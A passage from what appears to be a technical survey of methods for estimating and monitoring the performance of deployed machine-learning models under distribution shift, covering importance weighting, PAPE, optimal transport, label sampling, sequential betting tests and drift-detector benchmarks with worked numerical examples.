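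Importance weighting also requires reference examples of every kind of input in the new data, because it can't assign weight to inputs that are missing from the reference set. Inputs that were rare in the reference set but are now common get very large weights. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reference inputs belong to a group whose share rises from 1% to 50%. Those 10 inputs then carry half the weight in the estimate. The effective sample size, commonly approximated as (Σw)²/Σw² where w is an input's weight, falls to about 40.

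*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) combines weighting with confidence. It builds on an older method, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which recalibrates a two-class model on reference data and then adds up its probabilities. Suppose the model flags three patients with disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and clears two with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The expected counts are 2.2 true positives, 0.8 false positives, 0.4 false negatives and 1.6 true negatives, which give an estimated accuracy of 76% and an estimated F1 of about 0.79.

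The new method, PAPE, applies importance weights to the reference data before it recalibrates the model. If 90% of the images in the earlier example were taken at night, PAPE would map a confidence of 80% to an accuracy of 72%. Apart from sampling error, the error in the accuracy estimate cannot exceed the average calibration error that remains on the new data after recalibration.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) questions whether recalibration under covariate shift requires matching the whole input distribution, as importance weighting tries to do. Monitoring only average accuracy requires even less, because the model can be miscalibrated on individual inputs as long as overconfidence on some cancels underconfidence on others.

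### A comparison on census data

Białek and colleagues presented PAPE at NeurIPS in 2025, along with a comparison on tabular data. They used five yes-or-no prediction tasks from the US census, such as whether a person has a job, in each of the 50 states. They trained five types of model on data from 2015, used 2016 as reference data and estimated performance on successive windows of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, the comparison covered 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 windows.

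The table reports errors in units of standard error, which is how much a model's measured performance on 2,000 people typically varies by chance. For a model that is 80% accurate, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC, with a fitted regression | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
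| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even an estimator that always returned the true accuracy would have an error of about 0.8, because accuracy measured on 2,000 people varies by chance. PAPE is therefore close to the best possible at estimating accuracy, but importance weighting and CBPE are not much worse. For an 80% accurate model, PAPE's error is smaller than importance weighting's by less than 0.1 percentage points, and smaller than the error from assuming no change by about 0.6 points.

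ATC, the best estimator on images, was barely better than assuming no change on the census data, and worse for AUROC and F1. Garg and colleagues designed it to estimate only accuracy. The census shifts were also small, so an estimator's error can easily exceed the change it is meant to measure. Białek and colleagues found that assuming no change was accurate enough whenever performance moved by less than two standard errors. For larger changes, PAPE had the clearest advantage.

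The researchers who developed PAPE warn that it fails under concept shift and that it works best with few columns, because the weights become harder to estimate as columns are added. Three of the four work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compares estimators for two-class models on synthetic data under covariate shift. Plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. The paper also derives confidence intervals for the average-confidence estimate.

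Tziouvaras and colleagues summarise D3Bench, a benchmark that compared three open-source tools for detecting drift. The tool from Evidently AI stood out for general drift detection, while NannyML's was better at finding when a shift happened and judging its effect on accuracy. The benchmark covered only two tasks, detecting whether a room was occupied and predicting energy consumption, so its ranking may not hold for medical images or loan applications.

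### Moving reference labels to new inputs

Importance weighting assumes that an input keeps its meaning. Optimal transport, as a method of estimating accuracy, assumes that each case keeps its label while its recorded input changes. It looks for the cheapest way to turn the reference inputs into the new ones, by choosing how much of each reference input x to pair with each new input x′. With γ(x, x′) as that amount and c(x, x′) as the cost, usually a distance, it minimises

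Σ c(x, x′) γ(x, x′)

The pairing must assign all of the reference data to new inputs and give each new input its full share. Each new input then takes the labels of the reference inputs paired with it, weighted by how much it received from each, and the operator scores the model's predictions against these labels.

Suppose a temperature sensor read 10, 20 and 30 degrees on three machines, and only the machine at 30 was faulty. A model that flags readings above 21 was right about all three. The sensor now reads two degrees too high, giving 12, 22 and 32. Transport pairs each new reading with the old one just below it and carries over the labels "sound", "sound" and "faulty". The model now flags the second machine as well as the third, so its estimated accuracy falls from 100% to 67%, which matches its true accuracy.

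The pairing goes wrong when an input changes so much that it resembles a different class. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so direct transport may give it the wrong label. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, avoid this by pairing each window with the one before it. If γ_i gives the probabilities for going back from window i to window i − 1, then

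Ψ_t = product of γ_1, γ_2, …, γ_t

links window t to the labelled reference data. They prove that the error stays small if each step is small and similar inputs in neighbouring windows have similar labels. The upper limit on the error still grows with every step.

In one experiment, handwritten digits were gradually rotated by 180° over 20 steps. Stepwise transport's accuracy estimates were off by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for direct transport, 48 for ATC and 63 for importance weighting. The average errors were much closer on photographs with seven milder kinds of gradual change, including blur and changes in brightness. They were 5.4 points for stepwise transport, 6.6 for ATC, 9.6 for importance weighting and 13.5 for direct transport. ATC was clearly better than stepwise transport when the photographs were rotated.

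They also monitored a classifier that labelled American yearbook portraits as male or female. It was trained on portraits from 1930 to 1934, and its accuracy was steady until 1966, when it dropped sharply. Male students' hairstyles around 1980 resembled female students' hairstyles around 1930. Stepwise transport was the only method to reproduce the drop.

A related method, confidence optimal transport, uses the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. It pairs the new class probabilities with the reference labels and uses the transport cost as its estimate of the error rate. In the census comparison, its error in estimating accuracy was 2.10 standard errors, worse than assuming no change.

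### Why the same shift needs different estimators

In the music streaming example from the first section, recorded activity can fall because customers listen less or because a database join has failed. Suppose 20 of 100 reference customers are inactive, and 80% of the inactive customers and 10% of the active ones cancel. The model predicts that every inactive customer will cancel and every active one will stay, so its F1 is 0.73. In the new window, 50 of 100 customers have no recorded activity.

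If the 30 customers have really stopped listening, 80% of them will cancel. Importance weighting assumes this and gives an F1 of 0.84, which is higher than before because cancellations have become more common. If they are still active and a failed join has wiped their records, only 10% will cancel. Transport carries over their old labels and gives an F1 of 0.51.

Now suppose that 15 customers stop listening and a failed join wipes the records of 15 others. The true F1 is 0.70. The estimates don't change, because the recorded data are the same in all three cases:

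| What happened | True F1 | Importance weighting | Transport | Assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 customers stop listening | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| A failed join wipes 30 records | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 15 of each | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

In the last row, assuming no change is closest because one change raises F1 and the other lowers it.

Leest and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, found the same pattern with a public dataset from a music streaming service and a model built from decision trees. They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling less active customers, and a failed join by setting the activity columns to zero in a random half of the rows. These are the average errors in estimated F1 over 30 draws:

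| Change | Importance weighting | Transport | Assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Failed join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when behaviour changed but worse than assuming no change when the join failed. Transport was worse than assuming no change when behaviour changed, and its error there was much larger than importance weighting's error when the join failed. When both changes occurred, neither method beat assuming no change. A likely reason is that the two changes partly cancelled out in the worked example, so assuming no change had a smaller error with both than with either alone.

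Leest and colleagues identify the cause from information in the data pipeline, such as a log of failed joins. They apply the same fault to labelled reference data, then reweight those data to match the new population, using only columns or rows that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

In the case with 15 of each, the log would show that the join failed for about 23% of customers and that 35% of the others were inactive. Reweighting the reference data to 35% inactive customers and wiping 23% of the records gives the correct F1 of 0.70.

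They tested the method on twelve tabular datasets with real differences between populations and simulated faults. With missing values, its average error in F1 was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 4.8 for assuming no change and 12.2 for transport. On a set of loans with missing values, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate, with an F1 error of 2.9 points against the method's 3.4.

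These experiments assume that the operator knows which faults occurred. With four faults at once, errors grew as the number of unidentified faults increased. The method also misses changes in the population that the usable columns do not reflect. In a twelve-week example with the streaming data, it failed to show a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the observed cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The cause is unknown, and the drop occurred even without the simulated faults.

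### What a small labelled sample buys

An operator who can label a random sample of the new inputs doesn't need any of these assumptions. If the model's accuracy was a₀ and the operator wants to detect a fall to a₁, the number of labels needed is about

n = [ (1.645 √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.842 √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₀ − a₁) ]²

for a one-sided test at the 5% level that catches the fall 80% of the time. These are the results for a model known to have been 90% accurate:

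| Accuracy now | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |
| 89% | 5,730 |

With 250 labels, we would expect 25 errors if nothing had changed, and the operator should act on 34 or more. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact detection rate of this rule is about 76%. The number of labels needed hardly depends on window size, so 250 are enough for a window of 10,000 inputs or a million. The calculation assumes that the old accuracy is known precisely. If it was estimated from only a few hundred reference labels, the operator needs more new ones.

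Labels also reveal changes that no test on inputs can detect. In case C of the first section, accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. An operator who checks the labels of five randomly chosen inputs and acts on two or more errors would catch this fall 81% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2%.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels. The operator divides the window into groups, labels a random sample from each and combines the results:

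estimated accuracy = Σ (group's share of the window) × (accuracy in the group's sample)

Suppose the model is very confident on 80% of inputs. It is right on 98% of those and 58% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The most precise estimate comes from giving each group labels in proportion to its share of inputs times √(a(1 − a)), where a is the group's accuracy. Here the confident group gets 53% of the labels and the other group gets 47%. About 125 labels divided this way give the same precision as 250 labels on randomly chosen inputs.

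The operator has to guess the accuracies in advance, but a bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The confident group still needs a reasonable number of labels, or the operator would miss a model that had become confidently wrong.

Koebler and colleagues use labels to correct their transport estimates. An estimate is uncertain when the reference labels carried to a new input conflict, so they request labels for the most uncertain inputs first. On synthetic data, this kept uncertainty below their limit with 10 to 15 rounds of labelling in 100 steps, compared with 22 to 35 when inputs were chosen at random. But each round required labels for half of the window, which would be too expensive for many operators. Accuracy on the chosen inputs also doesn't estimate overall accuracy, because the method selects the hardest cases.

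Paying for labels helps only if the correct answers already exist. In the streaming illustration, labels took 37 days to arrive, so even a complete set would only show how well the model worked that long ago.

The labels that arrive first may not be a random sample either. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which combines labels with a model's predictions, gives the example of people in high-income areas, who are more likely to receive a label because they can attend medical appointments more easily. Suppose a model is 92% accurate for the half of patients with good access to care and 80% accurate for the other half. If 60% of the first half and 20% of the second have labels, accuracy is 89% on the labelled patients but 86% on all patients. Weighting each labelled patient by one over the probability of having a label (1/0.6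 or 1/0.2) corrects the estimate. This works only if, within each half, having a label is unrelated to whether the model was right.

Late labels can still be used to check the estimators. An operator can save each week's estimate and compare it with the measured accuracy when the labels arrive. If importance weighting has stayed within one point of the measured accuracy for a year, it has probably suited that year's shifts, but it could still be wrong the first time a data join fails.

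## Monitoring repeatedly over time

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate may be good enough for a single check, but it raises too many false alarms when run daily. If nothing shifts for 30 days and the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. After 90 days it is 99%.

An operator who plans exactly 30 daily tests can run each at a level of 0.05/30, or 0.17%, which is the Bonferroni correction applied to days instead of columns. Each window then needs about twice as many inputs than at 5% to detect the same shift 90% of the time. A monitor with no planned end cannot divide the 5% equally, but it can halve the level for each new test or make the level of test i proportional to 1/i², since both series have a finite sum. By day 30, however, the level is about one in 21 billion under the halving rule and about one in 30,000 under the other.

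Adding each day's data to the earlier data and testing again does not avoid the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated yes-or-no data with a known average and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about as often as intended. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. Correcting by the halving rule every 25 observations kept errors down, but the bound stopped getting closer to the true average as the data grew.

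### How long a window should be

A short window can reveal a large shift quickly, but detecting a small shift takes more data and so a longer wait. Suppose a model handles 50 inputs a day, is normally wrong on 10% of them, and the labels arrive immediately. The operator could raise an alarm at 12 errors in a day, 47 in a week or 166 in 30 days. Each rule produces about one false alarm every ten months. The table shows how many days each rule takes, on average, to raise an alarm if the error rate rises at the start of a window.

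| Error rate rises from 10% to | Daily windows | Weekly windows | 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 74 | 31 | 34 |
| 15% | 16 | 9 | 30 |
| 40% | 1 | 7 | 30 |

No window length is best for every shift. An operator worried about both sudden failures and slow decline can run both a daily and a monthly test, with a stricter significance level for each. Shifts that begin in the middle of a window take longer to detect, because the window also contains inputs from before the change. The same trade-off in window length applies whether the test uses inputs or model outputs.

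### Seasons and correlated inputs

Suppose a clinic collected its reference data in July, when 2% of patients had flu, and the share rises to 12% every January. A two-sample test will correctly find a difference every winter, but the operator learns nothing new from it. Comparing this January with last January removes the regular part of the change. However, one earlier January doesn't show how much Januaries normally differ, so the operator needs several years of data to set a sensible threshold. Weekly cycles are easier to handle because a window of 7 or 14 days always contains the same mix of weekdays.

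Correlated inputs can raise the false alarm rate, because most two-sample tests, including permutation tests that shuffle single inputs, treat inputs as independent. Suppose a window contains 1,000 scans, five from each of 200 patients, and the measured feature has a correlation of 0.5 between scans of the same patient. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what the test assumes, so the 1,000 scans carry as much information as about 333 independent ones. If the reference data have the same structure, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 26% of the time. Keeping each patient's scans together when shuffling corrects this, as does using only one scan per patient.

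### Bets that stay valid at any stopping time

Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long they run or how often the operator checks the results. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong.

Suppose the claim is that the model's error rate is at most 10%, and a gambler starts with £1 and bets against it. Each time a label shows that the model was wrong, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.9, and each time the model was right, it is multiplied by 0.9. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The operator can therefore raise an alarm when the money reaches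 £20, with a false alarm probability of at most 5% over the monitor's whole life.

If the error rate rises to 20%, the money typically reaches £20 after roughly 70 labelled cases. If it rises only to 15%, this takes roughly 450 cases with the same stakes, but about 250 with a more cautious bet that multiplies the money by 1.5 after an error and by 0.944 after a correct prediction. Practical methods adjust the stakes as evidence arrives, which is valid as long as each stake depends only on earlier cases.

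The same idea gives a lower bound on the error rate. The gambler makes a separate series of bets against every possible rate, and the bound is the lowest rate for which the gambler's money has not yet reached £20. A series of such bounds is called a confidence sequence, because all of them hold at once with 95% probability.

### Testing for a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test for a harmful shift directly. Their method needs labels for the deployed cases, although these may arrive late, in batches or for only some cases. It has four steps:

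1. Choose a loss that has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Choose a tolerance and a total false alarm probability, δ, which is usually split equally between the next two steps.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound, U, on the model's average loss, or risk, from the labelled reference data.
3. After each labelled deployment case or batch, update a lower bound, L, on the running risk, which is the expected loss averaged over all cases since deployment began.
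4. Raise an alarm as soon as L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. U is wrong with probability at most δ/2. L comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability that it ever exceeds the true running risk is also at most δ/2. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most δ. This guarantee holds during harmless shifts as well as when there is no shift, whereas an ordinary two-sample test limits false alarms only when there is no shift. It assumes that cases are independent, but their distribution may keep changing if the operator uses a type of bound that allows for this.

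The simplest formula for U is Hoeffding's:

U = average reference loss + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of reference cases. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points. Bounds that take account of the variance of the losses are tighter, and in one of the paper's simulations they gave a margin of about 2.5 points.

That margin limits which losses the test can detect. If the reference error rate is 8%, the margin 2.5 points and the tolerance five points, the alarm requires L to exceed 15.5%. A lasting error rate of 14% is harmful by the operator's definition, since it is six points above the reference rate, but the test will probably never raise an alarm. Collecting more deployment labels does not help, because the margin depends on the number of reference labels. Ten times as many reference labels would shrink it to about 0.8 points.

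Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on three kinds of corrupted MNIST images, counting a drop in accuracy of more than ten points as harmful. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. On CIFAR-10, they added fog of three densities and monitored a model that outputs a set of possible classes. Only the densest fog consistently lowered the share of sets containing the right answer by more than five points.

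### A failure after years of good service

The running risk is an average since deployment began, so a low error rate early on can delay detection of a later failure. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of its first 10,000 cases and on 25% after that, and the threshold is 10%. The true running risk does not pass 10% until more than 3,300 cases after the error rate rises, and L passes it later still. If the error rate had risen after 1,000 cases, the true running risk would have passed 10% after about 330 more.

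One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ days. With δ = 1/365, that is at least a year. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and reports that the expected delay in detecting a rise in average loss varies inversely with the size of the rise.

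### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale also uses bets, but against the claim that all the cases come from one distribution. It gives each new case a conformity score, such as minus the size of the model's error, and ranks the score among all those so far. It then converts the rank to a p-value, which is low for unusually poor predictions. If nothing shifts, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects low p-values might choose a bet that multiplies the money by 0.5/√p each time. This bet is fair when nothing has shifted, and the test raises an alarm when the money reaches £20, as before.

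This test detects change, which is not always harmful. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, one class grew from 25% to 75% of the data, which lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points. When the shift was present from the first case, the test did not detect it, because all the cases it compared came from the same shifted distribution. When 100 reference cases came first, it still missed the shift in many of 50 runs. Slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift also produced similar evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas were comparing the test with their own method, but the failure without reference cases follows from how the test works.

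Prinster and colleagues (2025) proposed weighted conformal test martingales, which, according to Solozobov, adapt to mild covariate shifts, detect harmful shifts quickly, and diagnose them as concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts. Weighted conformal methods generally weight each case as importance weighting does. If only the inputs have shifted and the weights are right, the p-values stay uniform and the martingale does not grow on average. If it grows, that indicates a change the weights do not explain. Because the diagnosis relies on these weights, it has the same weaknesses as importance weighting. The method also needs labels if the scores use the model's errors.

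### Adding machine-made labels to a few real ones

Labelling every case is often too expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones. A second model, such as a larger language model, supplies the synthetic labels. At each step, the estimated risk is

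η × (loss on the unlabelled cases, by synthetic labels) + (loss on the labelled cases, by true labels) − η × (loss on the labelled cases, by synthetic labels)

where each loss is an average and η sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1, and the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they imply 10%, but the true labels show 15%. The estimate is 12 + 15 − 10 = 17%.

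The last two terms correct for mistakes in the synthetic labels, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. The monitor uses these estimates in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas and keeps the test's guarantee. The guarantee holds for synthetic labels of any quality, but it requires at least one true label at each step, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions. The same-distribution condition would fail if labels arrived first for certain kinds of patient.

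Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In their first experiment, noise in CIFAR-10 images increased gradually, and the true risk passed the threshold at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the labels-only test. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In the second experiment, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200, and its risk passed the threshold at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and step 530 without them.

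Synthetic labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. Both experiments used a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is more than most operators would accept, and a stricter level would delay the alarms of both monitors. The delay also depended on the quality of the second model. In the language-model experiment with η fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 461 with the strongest model and at step 528 with the weakest, and the weakest was hardly better than using no synthetic labels.

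A weak second model can make the estimate noisier. With one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones, and similar error rates under true and synthetic labels, setting η to 1 reduces the variance only if the losses under the two kinds of label have a correlation above 0.53. A larger η also loosens the bound, because the estimates can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1. The monitor can choose η from earlier steps, which brought the alarm forward to step 450 with the strongest model and step 509 with the weakest.

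### Predicting errors without new labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that uses no labels after deployment. A second model, trained on labelled reference data, predicts how large the deployed model's error will be on each input, and inputs with a predicted error above a cut-off are flagged. The cut-off is chosen so that the deployed model's error was not large on at most 20% of the flagged reference inputs. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs flagged.

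Suppose the second model flags 10% of reference inputs, made up of 8% with large errors and 2% that are false flags. In deployment, it flags 25%. The method assumes that false flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, so it infers that the errors are large on at least 23%. It raises an alarm if the increase from 8% to 23% exceeds the tolerance and the margins for chance. If that assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit, as in the test with labels.

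The assumption fails if the deployed model receives many inputs that look difficult but that it handles well. It can also fail more mildly. Amoukou and colleagues found that the proportion of false flags among flagged inputs changed little in deployment. If that proportion stays at a fifth while the flagged share rises from 10% to 25%, false flags rise from 2% to 5% of all inputs. The real increase is then 12 points, not 15, so an alarm set at a tolerance of 13 points could be false. The method also misses pure concept shift.

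Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. They removed most examples of certain groups from the deployed model's training data, then gradually brought those groups back in deployment. The detector caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then tested it on natural shifts, using US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For each state, they trained a model on data from 2014 and tested it on other states and years. Here the detector caught only 48% of harmful shifts, but only 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error caught 67% of harmful shifts in the artificial tests and 1% in the census tests.

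This is some evidence that detectors without labels do worse on real shifts than on artificial ones, but the two experiments also used different datasets and different definitions of harm. An artificial shift counted as harmful if a sequential test with true labels detected it, while a natural shift counted if the error rose at all. The natural set may therefore include many tiny increases in error that no monitor could find quickly. The artificial shifts also suited the method, because they were built around groups on which the deployed model was likely to be weak, and a second model can learn to recognise such groups.

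### Comparing detectors on data streams

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which Cerqueira and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, compares 14 detectors that update with every case. Most track the classifier's errors and so need labels. The researchers used seven real datasets with between 8,563 and 100,000 cases, shuffled each one, and introduced a single change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each of four kinds of drift, both abrupt and gradual:

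- class prior drift, which drops some of the cases in one class;
- class swap, which gives all cases in one class the label of another;
- feature permutation, which puts the columns in a different, fixed order;
- feature filtering, which drops cases where one feature is above its earlier median.

An alarm counts as correct only if it comes after the change begins and no later than a set number of cases after it ends, which ranges from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. Earlier or later alarms are false, and a change with no alarm in time is a miss. The F1 score combines these outcomes. Normalised detection time divides the average delay by the longest acceptable delay, so an alarm 500 cases after an abrupt change scores 0.2 if the limit is 2,500. This measure leaves out missed changes, so a detector that catches only the obvious ones can look fast. The researchers therefore advise reading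 it together with the share of changes detected.

The table gives average F1 scores for abrupt drift:

| Detector | What it monitors | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | Errors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
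| GMA | Errors | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

SEED and STEPD did best overall. ABCD(X), which monitors only inputs, ranked first on abrupt feature permutation in every dataset but about 13th on both kinds of class change. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that it cannot detect changes that affect only the labels. That explains its low rank on class swaps, but the other class change, dropping cases from one class, also changes the mix of inputs. So does feature filtering, on which ABCD(X) ranked almost as low. A detector that monitors inputs may therefore still miss a change in them.

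Even the best-ranked detectors have low scores, partly because of repeated testing. Each stream contains only one change, so a detector that catches it but also raises three false alarms has an F1 of 0.4. GMA, an extreme case, caught nearly every change, but more than 90% of its alarms were false. It still had the best average rank on gradual feature filtering because the other detectors also did poorly there, so it helps an operator to look at the scores as well as the ranks.

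To choose each detector's settings, the researchers tried 30 random configurations on six datasets and tested the best one on the seventh, so no detector gained an advantage by being tuned on its test data. Most detectors performed better with tuning than with their default settings. STEPD owed much of its success to tuning, so it may perform worse than the benchmark suggests if an operator keeps the defaults.

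The main results come from one type of classifier, a decision tree that learns from each case as it arrives. The researchers tried four other classifiers on one dataset and one kind of drift, and concluded that the ranking of detectors was largely the same. There were large exceptions, however. The Page-Hinkley test, one of the worst detectors in the main results, had an F1 of 0.02 with the decision tree but 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, level with STEPD. The classifier also keeps learning after the change, so its errors may fall again before a detector has enough evidence, whereas a deployed model that nobody updates would go on making the same mistakes.

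Shuffling removes any earlier drift from the data, so the researchers know exactly when the change occurs. It also removes seasonal patterns and the correlation between neighbouring cases, so the benchmark can't show how many false alarms these would cause. The benchmark also provides every label immediately after the prediction. If a bank learned of fraud only after 60 days, any detector that tracks errors would raise its alarm 60 days later than in the benchmark.
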